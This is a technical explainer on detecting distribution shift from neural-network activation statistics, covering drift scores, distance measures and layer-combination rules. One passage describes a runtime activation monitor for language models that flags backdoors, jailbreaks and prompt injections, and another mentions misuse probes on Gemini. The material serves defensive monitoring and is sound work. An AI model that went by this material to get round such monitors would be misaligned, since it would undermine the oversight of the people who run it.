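# Detecting distribution shift from hidden-layer activation statistics in deployed neural networks

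## What a drift score measures and the terms it needs

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a machine-learning system and the inputs it receives in use. For example, a hospital might replace its scanner, or customers might start asking a support bot about a new product. The system seldom reports an error when this happens, but some of its answers get worse. One family of methods detects the shift by comparing the numbers a neural network computes internally on each new input with those it computed earlier on a sample of ordinary inputs, called the calibration set. The comparison produces a drift score, which is higher for more unusual inputs.

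A drift score measures how far the network's internal response to an input lies from its usual responses. The network's answer can still be right when the score is high, or wrong when it is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a distance cannot even settle whether an input comes from a different source, because a network may respond to a foreign input much as it does to a familiar one.

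### Layers, activations and misplaced confidence

A neural network computes in stages called layers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A small image classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs might have three of them. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the pixel values by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. The first layer's activations feed the second layer, the second's feed the third, and an output layer turns the third's into one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities. An activation statistic is any summary of a layer's activations on one input. In image networks, the units usually come in channels, which are grids of units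 that apply the same weights at different places in the picture, so a channel's mean or maximum is a natural statistic to use.

A language model works on the same principle, except that every layer holds a separate vector of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). Monitors usually read the residual stream, which holds the current representation of every token after each layer. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, describe it as the main thoroughfare for information in the network. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token at each, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million numbers, which a monitor has to summarize. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, average their measurements over all the tokens, while *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*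 (2026) uses only the last token's vector.

One reason to look inside the network is that the output probability can be high even when an input belongs to none of the classes. Softmax divides all the probability among the available classes. The cat-dog classifier has no "neither" class, so it must label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other. Li and colleagues point out that it may do so confidently if the photograph contains features that separate cats from dogs. Softmax also uses exponentials, which magnify small differences, so logits of 5 and 0 give 99.3% of the probability to the larger. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%.

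The geometry of many networks also makes them overconfident far from their training data. These networks use ReLU units, which output zero when the total is negative and the total itself otherwise, so the network computes a different linear function in each region of its input space. An input that moves away from the training data in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. The gap between the logits then generally keeps growing, and the top probability approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that this happens almost always. Newer designs still have the problem. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, describe current vision and language models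 as confident on inputs outside their training data, and Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, start from the same problem.

### In-distribution, out-of-distribution, and two kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution the monitor should treat as ordinary, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. We can observe a distribution only through samples.

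Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not; for example, a cat photographed through a fogged lens is still a cat. Semantic shift brings inputs from classes the network never learned, such as the airplane. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines both in terms of the input *x* and the label *y*. Under covariate shift, P(*x*) differs between training and use while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Under semantic shift, the labels in use do not overlap with the labels in training.

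The type of shift affects how likely an alarm is to mean wrong answers. Under semantic shift, the classifier has no correct answer available. Under covariate shift, it may still perform well, but even small changes can lower accuracy surprisingly far. Suresh and colleagues put single-character typos into 5% of the words in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam spanning many subjects. The typos didn't change the correct answers, yet accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

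For the cat-dog classifier, "different from the training data" is a workable definition of OOD because someone can inspect the data. The definition hardly works for a broadly pretrained language model, whose training text covers most of what people write about and usually cannot be inspected by outsiders. Lin and colleagues raise this difficulty for models that handle images and text together. To get inputs that were certainly new, Suresh and colleagues had to train their own small model, with 25 million parameters, on machine-written stories that they expected to contain no typos, and then add typos to its inputs.

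Shaheen and Mendelson start from an agent with a defined scope and count a request as OOD if it falls outside that scope. If a bank's assistant receives a question about organic chemistry, the question is OOD even though the model's training text surely included plenty of chemistry. It differs from the deployment reference, which is the body of inputs the operator expects. For language models, OOD has to mean this. The operator can at least collect a sample of the reference, while nobody outside the developer can do the same for the pretraining data. But the reference changes over time. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, counts interaction protocols and users' goals as part of a language model's target distribution, and describes a feedback loop in which outputs influence users, who then adapt their prompts.

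### From activations to an alarm

Most drift monitors follow the same steps, though they differ in nearly every detail. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) carry out all of these steps on four language models with 28 to 48 layers. They try to detect backdoors (behaviour that an attacker plants during training and sets off with a trigger), jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (hostile instructions in material the model processes).

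1. Record the activations at each layer. Min and colleagues do this at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any of its reply.
2. Summarise each layer. They take the change in the activation vector from one layer to the next.
3. Score each layer against the calibration set, here 200 clean examples. Their layer score is a simplified Mahalanobis distance, meaning a distance from the calibration mean that allows for how much each direction normally varies.
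4. Combine the layer scores, after putting them on a common scale, into one drift score.
5. Compare the drift score with a threshold. They place it so that about 10% of clean inputs should exceed it. Other monitors convert the score into a conformal p-value, which expresses its rank among the calibration scores.
6. Act. In this system the user gets a safe fallback message in place of the model's reply.

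In the backdoor tests, the monitor flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of clean inputs, depending on the model, instead of the intended 10%. A threshold computed on a calibration set is an estimate, so the actual false-alarm rate can differ from the intended one.

The last step gets less attention than the others. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources on all kinds of monitoring. They found that tools largely automate detecting and reporting problems, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation. Only nine evaluate it in live production, and most evidence about drift scores likewise comes from benchmarks rather than live production.

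Drift scores are easy to confuse with activation probes because both use the same hidden-layer activations. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on labelled examples of what they want to catch, so it detects inputs that resemble known harm. A drift score needs no examples of harm and detects only that an input is unlike ordinary use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for cyber-attack requests, which informed the ones Google now runs on its Gemini models. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) contrasts probes with text monitors, in which a second language model reads the conversation. Distribution shift can also affect probes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones.

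Flagging a single input is also a different task from detecting a change in the whole stream. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of ordinary inputs. An unchanged stream would then produce about 50 flags in 1,000 inputs. If the next 1,000 inputs produce 90 flags, the stream has almost certainly changed, even if no single input looks alarming. A very strange input can also deserve a flag when the stream has not changed. Statisticians treat the stream problem as change-point detection, where the goal is to raise an alarm soon after the change and rarely before it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to language models and adds that the change may be in the model, the retrieval system or the tools rather than in the prompts.

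### Three meanings of "calibration"

We use "calibrate" as it is used in drift monitoring, to mean running a reference sample through the network and computing statistics and a threshold from it.

Elsewhere in machine learning, "calibrated" usually describes probabilities. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from copying, tested a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that its median top probability exceeded 0.99999. To be calibrated, the classifier would have to make at most one error per 100,000 answers in the more confident half of its answers.

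Engineers who compress a network use "calibration" in another sense. They store the network's numbers with fewer bits, and to choose the range those bits should span, they run sample inputs through the network and record how large the activations get. These inputs are also called a "calibration set", so they are easy to confuse with the set used for drift detection. But a sample that gives good number ranges may represent ordinary use poorly.

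### Error rates, and a trap in the literature

The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that a monitor flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but can't reduce either, so a monitor can't be judged on one rate alone. A common summary is the miss rate at 5% false alarms, which is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to flag 5% of ordinary inputs.

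AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher drift score than a random ordinary one (ties aside), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the noise experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave noise an average confidence of 91%, but it usually gave real digits even more. Using low confidence as the warning sign therefore separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90, even though the confidences were poor estimates of probability. However, a deployed detector works at one threshold, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, points out. A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold its operator needs.

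Papers define "false positive rate" (FPR) differently because they disagree on which class is "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ordinary inputs as positive, so its FPR at a 95% true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR is the share of ordinary inputs that raise a false alarm. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between the two conventions without saying so. Both were still in use in 2026, the first in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* and the second in *Trust The Typical*, by Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues.

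The meaning of a false positive rate (FPR) depends on which class is called positive. Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR of 2.0% on a benchmark of offensive language, against 75.2% for the best competing method. Their FPR is the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. A reader used to the other convention would take it for the share of harmful prompts missed, which that threshold fixes at 5%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as long as the sign of the score is reversed when the classes are swapped. Every FPR below is labeled with the inputs it counts.

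### A short history

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" in 2016 and introducing the simplest detector, a check for low output confidence. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) instead measured Mahalanobis distances at several hidden layers and combined them. They tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs. With 5% of ordinary images flagged, their full method detected 96.4% of the OOD inputs, compared with 32.5% for output confidence. Most later detectors still relied on the final layer, according to *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026), and interest in the intermediate layers has revived only recently. By 2026,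 researchers were also applying these ideas to language models. Min and colleagues score every layer, while *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* compares each prompt's activations with those of safe prompts only. Barkley and colleagues check a prompt's hidden representation before the model starts to reply, which takes 5.4 milliseconds on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B.

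## Measuring how unusual an input looks at one layer

How a monitor summarizes a layer's activations matters as much as how it measures their distance from the calibration set, because the distance score cannot reflect differences that the summary removes.

### Summaries for image networks

The last convolutional layer of an image classifier might have 512 channels, each a 7-by-7 grid of activations. Most classifiers average each channel over its grid before the output layer, an operation called global average pooling. This helps with classification because an object's class doesn't depend on where it appears in the picture. Most detectors reuse these averages, which the network already computes.

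But an average doesn't measure how the activations vary across the grid. Suppose a channel outputs 1 at all 49 positions for one photograph, while for another it outputs 49 at one position and 0 everywhere else. The mean is 1 for both, but the maximum rises from 1 to 49 and the standard deviation (SD) from 0 to about 6.9.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, tested whether the statistics lost by averaging each channel help detection. They replaced each channel's mean with either its maximum or its mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation (SD), then passed the result to a nearest-neighbor detector, which measures the distance to the closest training images. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For Swin-B, an image transformer, mean plus SD cut the average miss rate at 5% false alarms from 69.1% to 37.2% over five out-of-distribution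 datasets, while the maximum cut it only to 66.7%. For ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, mean plus SD cut the miss rate from 67.2% to 39.4%, but the maximum raised it to 80.7%.

In the related paper *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues cap each channel's statistic, sum the results over all channels, and multiply an existing detector's score by the total. Their results only partly support the idea that pooling discards information detectors need. With ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, using the maximum reduced the nearest-neighbor detector's miss rate from 66.8% to 37.5%, while using the mean reduced it only to 52.8%. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, however, the mean did best, reducing the miss rate from 64.1% to 31.1%, compared with 39.6% for the maximum. Pooling preserves the mean, so recovering lost information can't explain that gain, and the capping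 and multiplying must account for it. The median made detection worse on every benchmark. Computing the SDs adds less than 0.01% to the computation needed to run ResNet-50.

The best summary also depends on the kind of OOD input. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) records each channel's minimum, maximum and active fraction, which is the share of grid positions where the unit's total is positive. On a CIFAR-10 network tested with very different images, such as handwritten digits and textures, the active fraction reached an AUROC of 0.958, against 0.925 for the features that feed the output layer. On a CIFAR-100 network tested with OOD photographs of similar objects, those features did better, with 0.796 against 0.721 for the active fraction. Combining all the statistics gave 0.945 in the first test and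 0.775 in the second, in each case between the other two scores.

### Summaries for language models

Prompts differ in length, so a monitor for a language model has to turn a varying number of token vectors into a list of fixed size.

A monitor can use the last token's vector. The model predicts the next token from this vector, and each layer lets it draw on all the earlier tokens. But training teaches the model to carry forward what helps with prediction, so an odd passage early in a long prompt may have little effect on the vector.

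Averaging over tokens gives every part of the prompt equal weight, so a few unusual tokens have little effect on the result. If 20 tokens out of 1,000 are unusual, the average moves by only one-fiftieth of their typical displacement. The average reflects word order only as far as the individual vectors do. Averages also vary less over long prompts than over short ones, so prompt length alone can affect the score.

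A monitor can also use the change in the residual stream from one layer to the next, as Min and colleagues do. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the change is that layer's contribution. However, two prompts with very different vectors can receive the same addition, in which case the change doesn't distinguish them.

### Scoring each unit separately

Scores differ in what the monitor must keep from the calibration set. The table shows how much it must store for one layer with 4,096 numbers per input and 200 calibration inputs, not divided into classes.

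| Score | What the monitor keeps | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Per-unit z-scores | a mean and an SD for each unit | 8,192 |
| Bounding box | a minimum and a maximum for each unit | 8,192 per box |
| Nearest neighbors | every calibration vector | 819,200 |
| Full Mahalanobis distance | a mean vector and a covariance matrix | 8,394,752 |

The simplest method gives each unit a z-score, which is the number of SDs by which the unit's activation differs from its calibration mean:

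*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *x* is the new activation, *m* is the unit's calibration mean and *s* is its standard deviation. The squared diagonal distance is the sum of all the squared z-scores.

A z-score measures how unusual an input is only if values farther from the mean are rarer. Suppose a unit outputs about 0 for dogs and about 10 for cats, with a mean of 5. An input that produces exactly 5 gets a z-score of zero, even if no calibration input produced a value near 5.

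*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) builds a histogram for each unit from training images. An input scores as ordinary at a unit if its value falls in a range that training images often reached, and the method averages the scores over all units. It also multiplies each activation by a gradient that reflects the unit's influence on the output, so the histogram alone may not explain the method's performance. On CIFAR-100, it missed an average of 40.1% of out-of-distribution images across four sets, compared with 72.3% for a Mahalanobis detector. On one of the four, the scene collection Places365, it missed 73.6%.

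### Allowing for correlation

Separate z-scores also ignore correlations between units. Suppose two units each have mean 0 and SD 1, with a correlation of 0.9. An input at (1.5, −1.5) is more unusual than one at (2, 2), because the units are usually high or low together. But the squared diagonal distance is larger for (2, 2), at 2² + 2² = 8, than for (1.5, −1.5), at 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5.

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 along the diagonal where both units rise together, and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. The first input lies on the first diagonal, so its squared distance is 8 / 1.9, about 4.2. The second lies on the other diagonal, so its squared distance is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45. If the activations follow a normal distribution, about 12% of ordinary inputs lie at least as far out as the first,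 and fewer than two in ten billion lie at least as far out as the second.

For any number of units, the squared distance is

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

where *x* is the input's vector, *μ* the calibration mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which holds each unit's variance and the covariance of every pair. The inverse Σ⁻¹ divides the deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction.

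A single mean is a poor reference when the inputs form clusters. For example, the midpoint between a cluster of cat photographs and a cluster of dog photographs may be far from any ordinary photograph. Lee and colleagues therefore computed one mean per class and scored an input by its distance to the nearest one. They used the same covariance matrix for every class, computed by averaging the products of each image's deviations from its own class mean. Sharing the matrix saves storage and pools the data from all classes, but it assumes that every class has the same spread. A monitor for a language model usually has no classes to work with, in which case it uses a single mean.

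### Too few inputs for a covariance matrix

ImageNet has over a million training images, more than enough to estimate a covariance matrix for a layer of about 1,000 features. But an operator with 200 calibration prompts and 4,096 numbers per prompt would have to estimate a matrix with 8,390,656 distinct entries from only 819,200 numbers.

Two points define a line and three define a plane, so the activations of 200 inputs vary in at most 199 dimensions. In the remaining 3,897 directions of a 4,096-dimensional layer, their estimated variance is zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The Mahalanobis distance uses that inverse to divide by the variance in each direction. Almost any new input, however ordinary, would differ from the sample in at least one zero-variance direction and so would lie infinitely far away. Inverting the matrix requires at least 4,097 inputs, and a reliable inverse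 requires many more, because the distance depends heavily on the smallest variances, which small samples underestimate.

Shrinkage is the usual remedy. It replaces the estimated matrix *S* with a blend:

(1 − *λ*) *S* + *λ* *v* *I*

Here *v* is the average variance of the units, *I* is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. Directions that had zero variance now have variance *λv*, so the inverse exists. In the two-unit example, *λ* = 0.5 lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.45 and changes the squared distances from 4.2 and 45 to 5.5 and 8.2. With *λ* = 1, the correlation disappears and the distances return to 8 and 4.5.

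If *λ* is very small, the 3,897 unobserved directions dominate the score, because the monitor divides any deviation there by a tiny number. If *λ* is large, the score leaves out most of the correlations that the full distance was meant to capture. Statisticians have formulas for choosing *λ* from the sample. An operator can also keep only the directions in which the sample varies most, but then the monitor cannot detect a shift in any other direction.

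### Why the distance fails on some networks

Even with plenty of data, the Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and badly on others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied the features that feed the output layer of ImageNet classifiers and traced the failures to the length of the feature vectors. One of their OOD sets was NINCO, a collection of photographs whose makers removed anything that belongs to an ImageNet class. With 5% of ordinary images flagged, the distance missed 58.2% of NINCO images for SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, but only 31.3% for a vision transformer (ViT) with 84.5% accuracy.

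The distance is based on the assumptions that the features of each class follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution and that every class has the same covariance matrix.

To test whether the features were normally distributed, Müller and Hein measured the norm, or length, of each feature vector. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from one normal distribution nearly all have similar norms, because the fluctuations of many features largely cancel out. The squared norm stays close to the sum of the variances plus the squared norm of the mean. Müller and Hein drew simulated features from the normal distributions they had fitted to SwinV2-B's features. The simulated norms varied little, but the real norms varied widely, both within and between classes. The real features also had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce in each of the three directions they plotted.

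To test the second assumption, they measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance. If Σ is the shared matrix and Σ_c the matrix of class *c*, they form

*A* = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_c − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

which expresses the difference relative to the shared matrix. For a random direction *u* of length 1, the relative difference in variance is *u*ᵀ*Au*. The average of its square over all directions, and then over all classes, was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT. A value of 0.26 means that a class's variance typically differs from the shared variance by about half.

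These violations make OOD inputs with small norms look ordinary. Suppose a one-dimensional feature averages 2 with an SD of 0.5 in one class, and 10 with an SD of 4 in another, equally large class. The shared variance is the average of 0.25 and 16, so the shared SD is about 2.85. An input at zero is very unusual for the first class, at four of that class's own SDs below its mean, but it is only 0.7 shared SDs below that mean.

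Müller and Hein demonstrated the effect by multiplying SwinV2-B's features for OOD images by a constant and leaving those for ordinary images unchanged. Doubling the OOD features lowered the miss rate to zero, and halving them raised it to 100%. The miss rate was still 100% when the constant was zero, which gave every OOD image the same all-zero feature vector.

Blank and single-color pictures tend to produce small norms, which helps explain why the distance failed on some supposedly easy cases. The SwinV2 detector missed at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 kinds of synthetic image. A rule that flags small norms would not solve the problem, because the natural photographs in NINCO often had larger norms than ordinary images.

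### Normalizing the features

Müller and Hein fix this by dividing every feature vector by its norm, both before estimating the class means and the covariance and before scoring a new input. All vectors then have length 1, so only their direction counts. For SwinV2-B, the mismatch between class variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The false alarms also spread more evenly, with the flagged ordinary images coming from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634. The number of synthetic image types that defeated the SwinV2 detector dropped from 10 to zero.

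The method lowered the miss rate, averaged over five OOD sets, for 41 of the 44 networks tested. The overall average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The next table gives results for NINCO alone.

| Network | Miss rate before normalizing | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg2" training | 69.8% | 45.9% |
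| Average of all 44 | 53.8% | 42.9% |

The 18.4% miss rate for ConvNeXtV2-L was the lowest of any network and method in the comparison, but almost one in five OOD images still went undetected. The relative Mahalanobis distance, an older fix, subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the classes together. Its miss rate averaged 49.2%.

Normalizing made OOD detection worse on the first ViT. Its norms already varied little, so there was no problem to fix. The second ViT comes from the same pretrained network and differs only in its fine-tuning settings. It classifies ImageNet slightly more accurately, yet the original distance missed more than twice as many OOD images on it as on the first. An operator who retrains a network therefore can't assume that the old layer score will still work, even if accuracy has gone up.

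In principle, normalization can also hide a shift entirely, because it removes any change that makes all the activations weaker or stronger by the same factor. Yahiaoui and colleagues, who normalize most of their statistics, point out the same limitation.

### Nearest neighbors

A nearest-neighbor detector makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It stores the calibration vectors and scores a new input by its distance to the *k*-th closest one:

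score(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x*₍ₖ₎‖

where *x*₍ₖ₎ is that stored vector and the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. Clusters cause no difficulty, because an input only has to be close to a few stored examples. No matrix needs inverting, so 200 inputs are enough to compute a score. They may not be enough to compute a good one, since an ordinary but uncommon request will look strange if the sample contains nothing like it. Straight-line distance also treats a deviation of a given size the same in every direction, so units with large variances dominate. Storage grows with the calibration set, and a large set needs a search index that the operator must keep up to date.

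Published comparisons conflict on whether nearest neighbors beats the Mahalanobis distance. Two papers tested both methods on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, using the same two sets of OOD images that resemble ImageNet images. Yahiaoui and colleagues report miss rates of 70.9% for nearest neighbors and 85.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein report the opposite order, with 88.3% for nearest neighbors and 75.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. The results probably differ because the papers used differently trained copies of the network, which would fit the results for the two ViTs.

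### Bounding boxes

A bounding box records the lowest and highest calibration values of each statistic. The original 2020 version of the method flagged an input if any value at its chosen layer fell outside the box. That rule becomes unusable when there are many statistics. With 199 calibration inputs, a new ordinary input is equally likely to take any of 200 ranks on a given statistic, so it has a 2-in-200 chance of ranking lowest or highest and falling outside the box. With 4,096 statistics, an ordinary input falls outside on about 41 of them on average.

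Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore count the violations, or add up their sizes. If *Lⱼ* and *Uⱼ* are the lower and upper limits for statistic *j*, the simpler score is

score(*x*) = the number of *j* for which *xⱼ* < *Lⱼ* or *xⱼ* > *Uⱼ*

The method divides each class into clusters and builds a box for each cluster, because one box around all the data would contain a lot of empty space. The score is the lowest count among the boxes of the predicted class. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images in the class, so a class with 5,000 images has 70 boxes. When the predicted class is uncertain, a variant averages the scores over all classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

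Building the method's boxes for CIFAR-100 took 60 seconds, including 46 seconds to run the network, and scoring the whole test set took 0.8 seconds. On OOD images very different from CIFAR-100, the method missed 41.4%, compared with 53.7% for nearest neighbors and 72.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. On images of similar objects, it missed 60.7%, about the same as the 61.2% for nearest neighbors. The comparison did not include Mahalanobis++, so normalizing the features may explain part of the method's lead over the Mahalanobis distance.

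Like z-scores, boxes check each unit separately, so they can miss unusual combinations of values. In the two-unit example, a box from −2 to 2 on each unit contains the point (1.5, −1.5), even though that point was by far the more unusual of the two inputs. The limits also depend entirely on the most extreme calibration inputs, so one odd input can widen a box considerably.

### Gram matrices

Sastry and Oore's *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices* (2020) used pairs of channels. The Gram matrix of a convolutional layer has one entry for each pair, which is the product of the two channels' activations summed over all grid positions:

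*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*) *F*ⱼ(*p*)

where *F*ᵢ(*p*) is the activation of channel *i* at position *p*. The entry is large when two channels are strongly active in the same places, which pooled averages can't reveal. The detector stores the range of each entry over the training images and adds up how far a new input falls outside those ranges. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, so the ranges take 262,656 numbers for each class.

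The approach assumes that OOD inputs change how channels activate together, and this holds for some inputs much more than others. In a CIFAR-100 benchmark that Liu and colleagues report, the Gram-matrix method missed 20.1% of house-number photographs, fewer than their own method did, but it missed 89.5% of textures and 94.7% of Places365 scenes.

### A three-layer example

Raw distances are hard to compare between layers, whichever distance measure the monitor uses, because layers differ in how many units they have and how much those units vary. The monitor can put the distances on a common scale by computing a second z-score for the distance itself.

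Suppose the cat-dog classifier with three hidden layers has a calibration set of 199 ordinary photographs. For each photograph, the monitor computes a distance at every layer, using a mean and covariance estimated from the other photographs. Including the photograph itself would make its distance too small, because it would help define the center. The monitor then records the mean and SD of the 199 distances at each layer. A new photograph has the distances shown below. All the numbers are invented.

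| Layer | Mean calibration distance | SD | New photograph's distance | Layer score (*z*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 27 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

The photograph's raw distance is largest at layer 2 but most unusual at layer 1, where it is two standard deviations above the average. No single layer gives strong evidence that anything is wrong. If the calibration distances followed a normal distribution, about 2% of ordinary photographs would have a distance at least this large at layer 1, 4% at layer 2 and 7% at layer 3.

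## Combining the layers into one drift score

In the three-layer example, the new photograph had layer scores of 2.0, 1.75 and 1.5, none of which would justify an alarm by itself. Whether the three together justify one depends on the rule that combines them and on how often the layers deviate together on ordinary photographs.

### Why the layers need a common scale

If a monitor added up the raw distances, the most variable layer would dominate the total. In the example, the calibration distances for layers 1, 2 and 3 have SDs of 2, 4 and 1. If the layers vary independently, layer 2 accounts for 16/21, or 76%, of the variance of the sum. A shift that affected only layer 3 would have to raise that layer's distance by four of its SDs to change the total as much as a routine one-SD fluctuation at layer 2.

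Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, describe two older ways to make layers' scores comparable. Some detectors convert each layer's score to a z-score, as the example does, and the Gram-matrix detector divides each layer's deviation by its average on ordinary images. Both methods give the scores a similar typical size, but their distributions can still have different shapes. A z-score of 3 might occur once in 50 ordinary inputs at one layer and once in 1,000 at another. Raghuram and colleagues therefore convert each score into a p-value, the share of ordinary inputs that score at least as high at that layer. On ordinary inputs, these p-values are roughly uniform between 0 and 1 at every layer, regardless of the original distribution.

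Converting to p-values loses some information. With 199 calibration photographs, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 200, or 0.005. A new photograph gets that value whether it is slightly or vastly more unusual than the most extreme calibration photograph. Its z-scores would preserve the difference.

### The combination rules

The table lists six common rules for a network with *K* monitored layers. In it, *z* is a layer's z-score, *p* its p-value and *s* its unscaled score.

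| Rule | Combined score | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (*z*₁ + … + *z*_K) / *K* | many layers deviate a little |
| Maximum | the largest *z*, or the smallest *p* | one layer deviates a lot |
| Fisher | −2 (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_K) | many layers deviate moderately |
| Simes | the smallest value of *K* *p*₍ᵢ₎ / *i*, where *p*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest p-value | one or a few layers deviate a lot |
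| Mahalanobis distance | √(*z*ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *z*), where *C* holds the correlations between layers | the layers depart from their usual joint pattern |
| Learned weights | *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*_K*s*_K | the shift resembles the OOD examples that set the weights |

Fisher's rule can combine several weak pieces of evidence into stronger evidence. If the layer scores follow a normal distribution, the photograph's one-sided p-values are 0.023, 0.040 and 0.067. Their natural logarithms sum to −9.7, and Fisher's statistic is −2 times that sum, or 19.4. If the layers are independent, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per layer, and 0.35% of ordinary photographs would score 19.4 or higher.

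Simes's rule gives a much weaker result for the same photograph. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 3/1, the next by 3/2 and the largest by 3/3, which gives 0.068, 0.060 and 0.067. The smallest of these, 0.060, is the combined p-value. An operator who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would get an alarm from Fisher's rule but not from Simes's.

The order reverses for an input that is strange at one layer only. Call the original photograph A, and suppose that photograph B has z-scores of 3.5, 0 and 0. If the layers are independent and normally distributed, the rules give these p-values:

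| Rule | Photograph A (2.0, 1.75, 1.5) | Photograph B (3.5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0012 | 0.022 |
| Maximum | 0.067 | 0.0007 |
| Fisher | 0.0035 | 0.0034 |
| Simes | 0.060 | 0.0007 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.025 | 0.007 |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the average would flag only A, while Simes and the maximum would flag only B. Fisher's rule does about equally well on both, because a single very small p-value has a large negative logarithm.

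Layers that carry no evidence weaken all of these rules. If the network had nine more layers and photograph A had a z-score of zero at each, its Fisher p-value would rise from 0.0035 to 0.13. With the maximum z-score, every extra layer adds another chance of a false alarm, so the cutoff has to rise. The cutoff that flags 5% of ordinary inputs is 1.64 with one layer, 2.12 with three and 2.95 with 32, again assuming independence.

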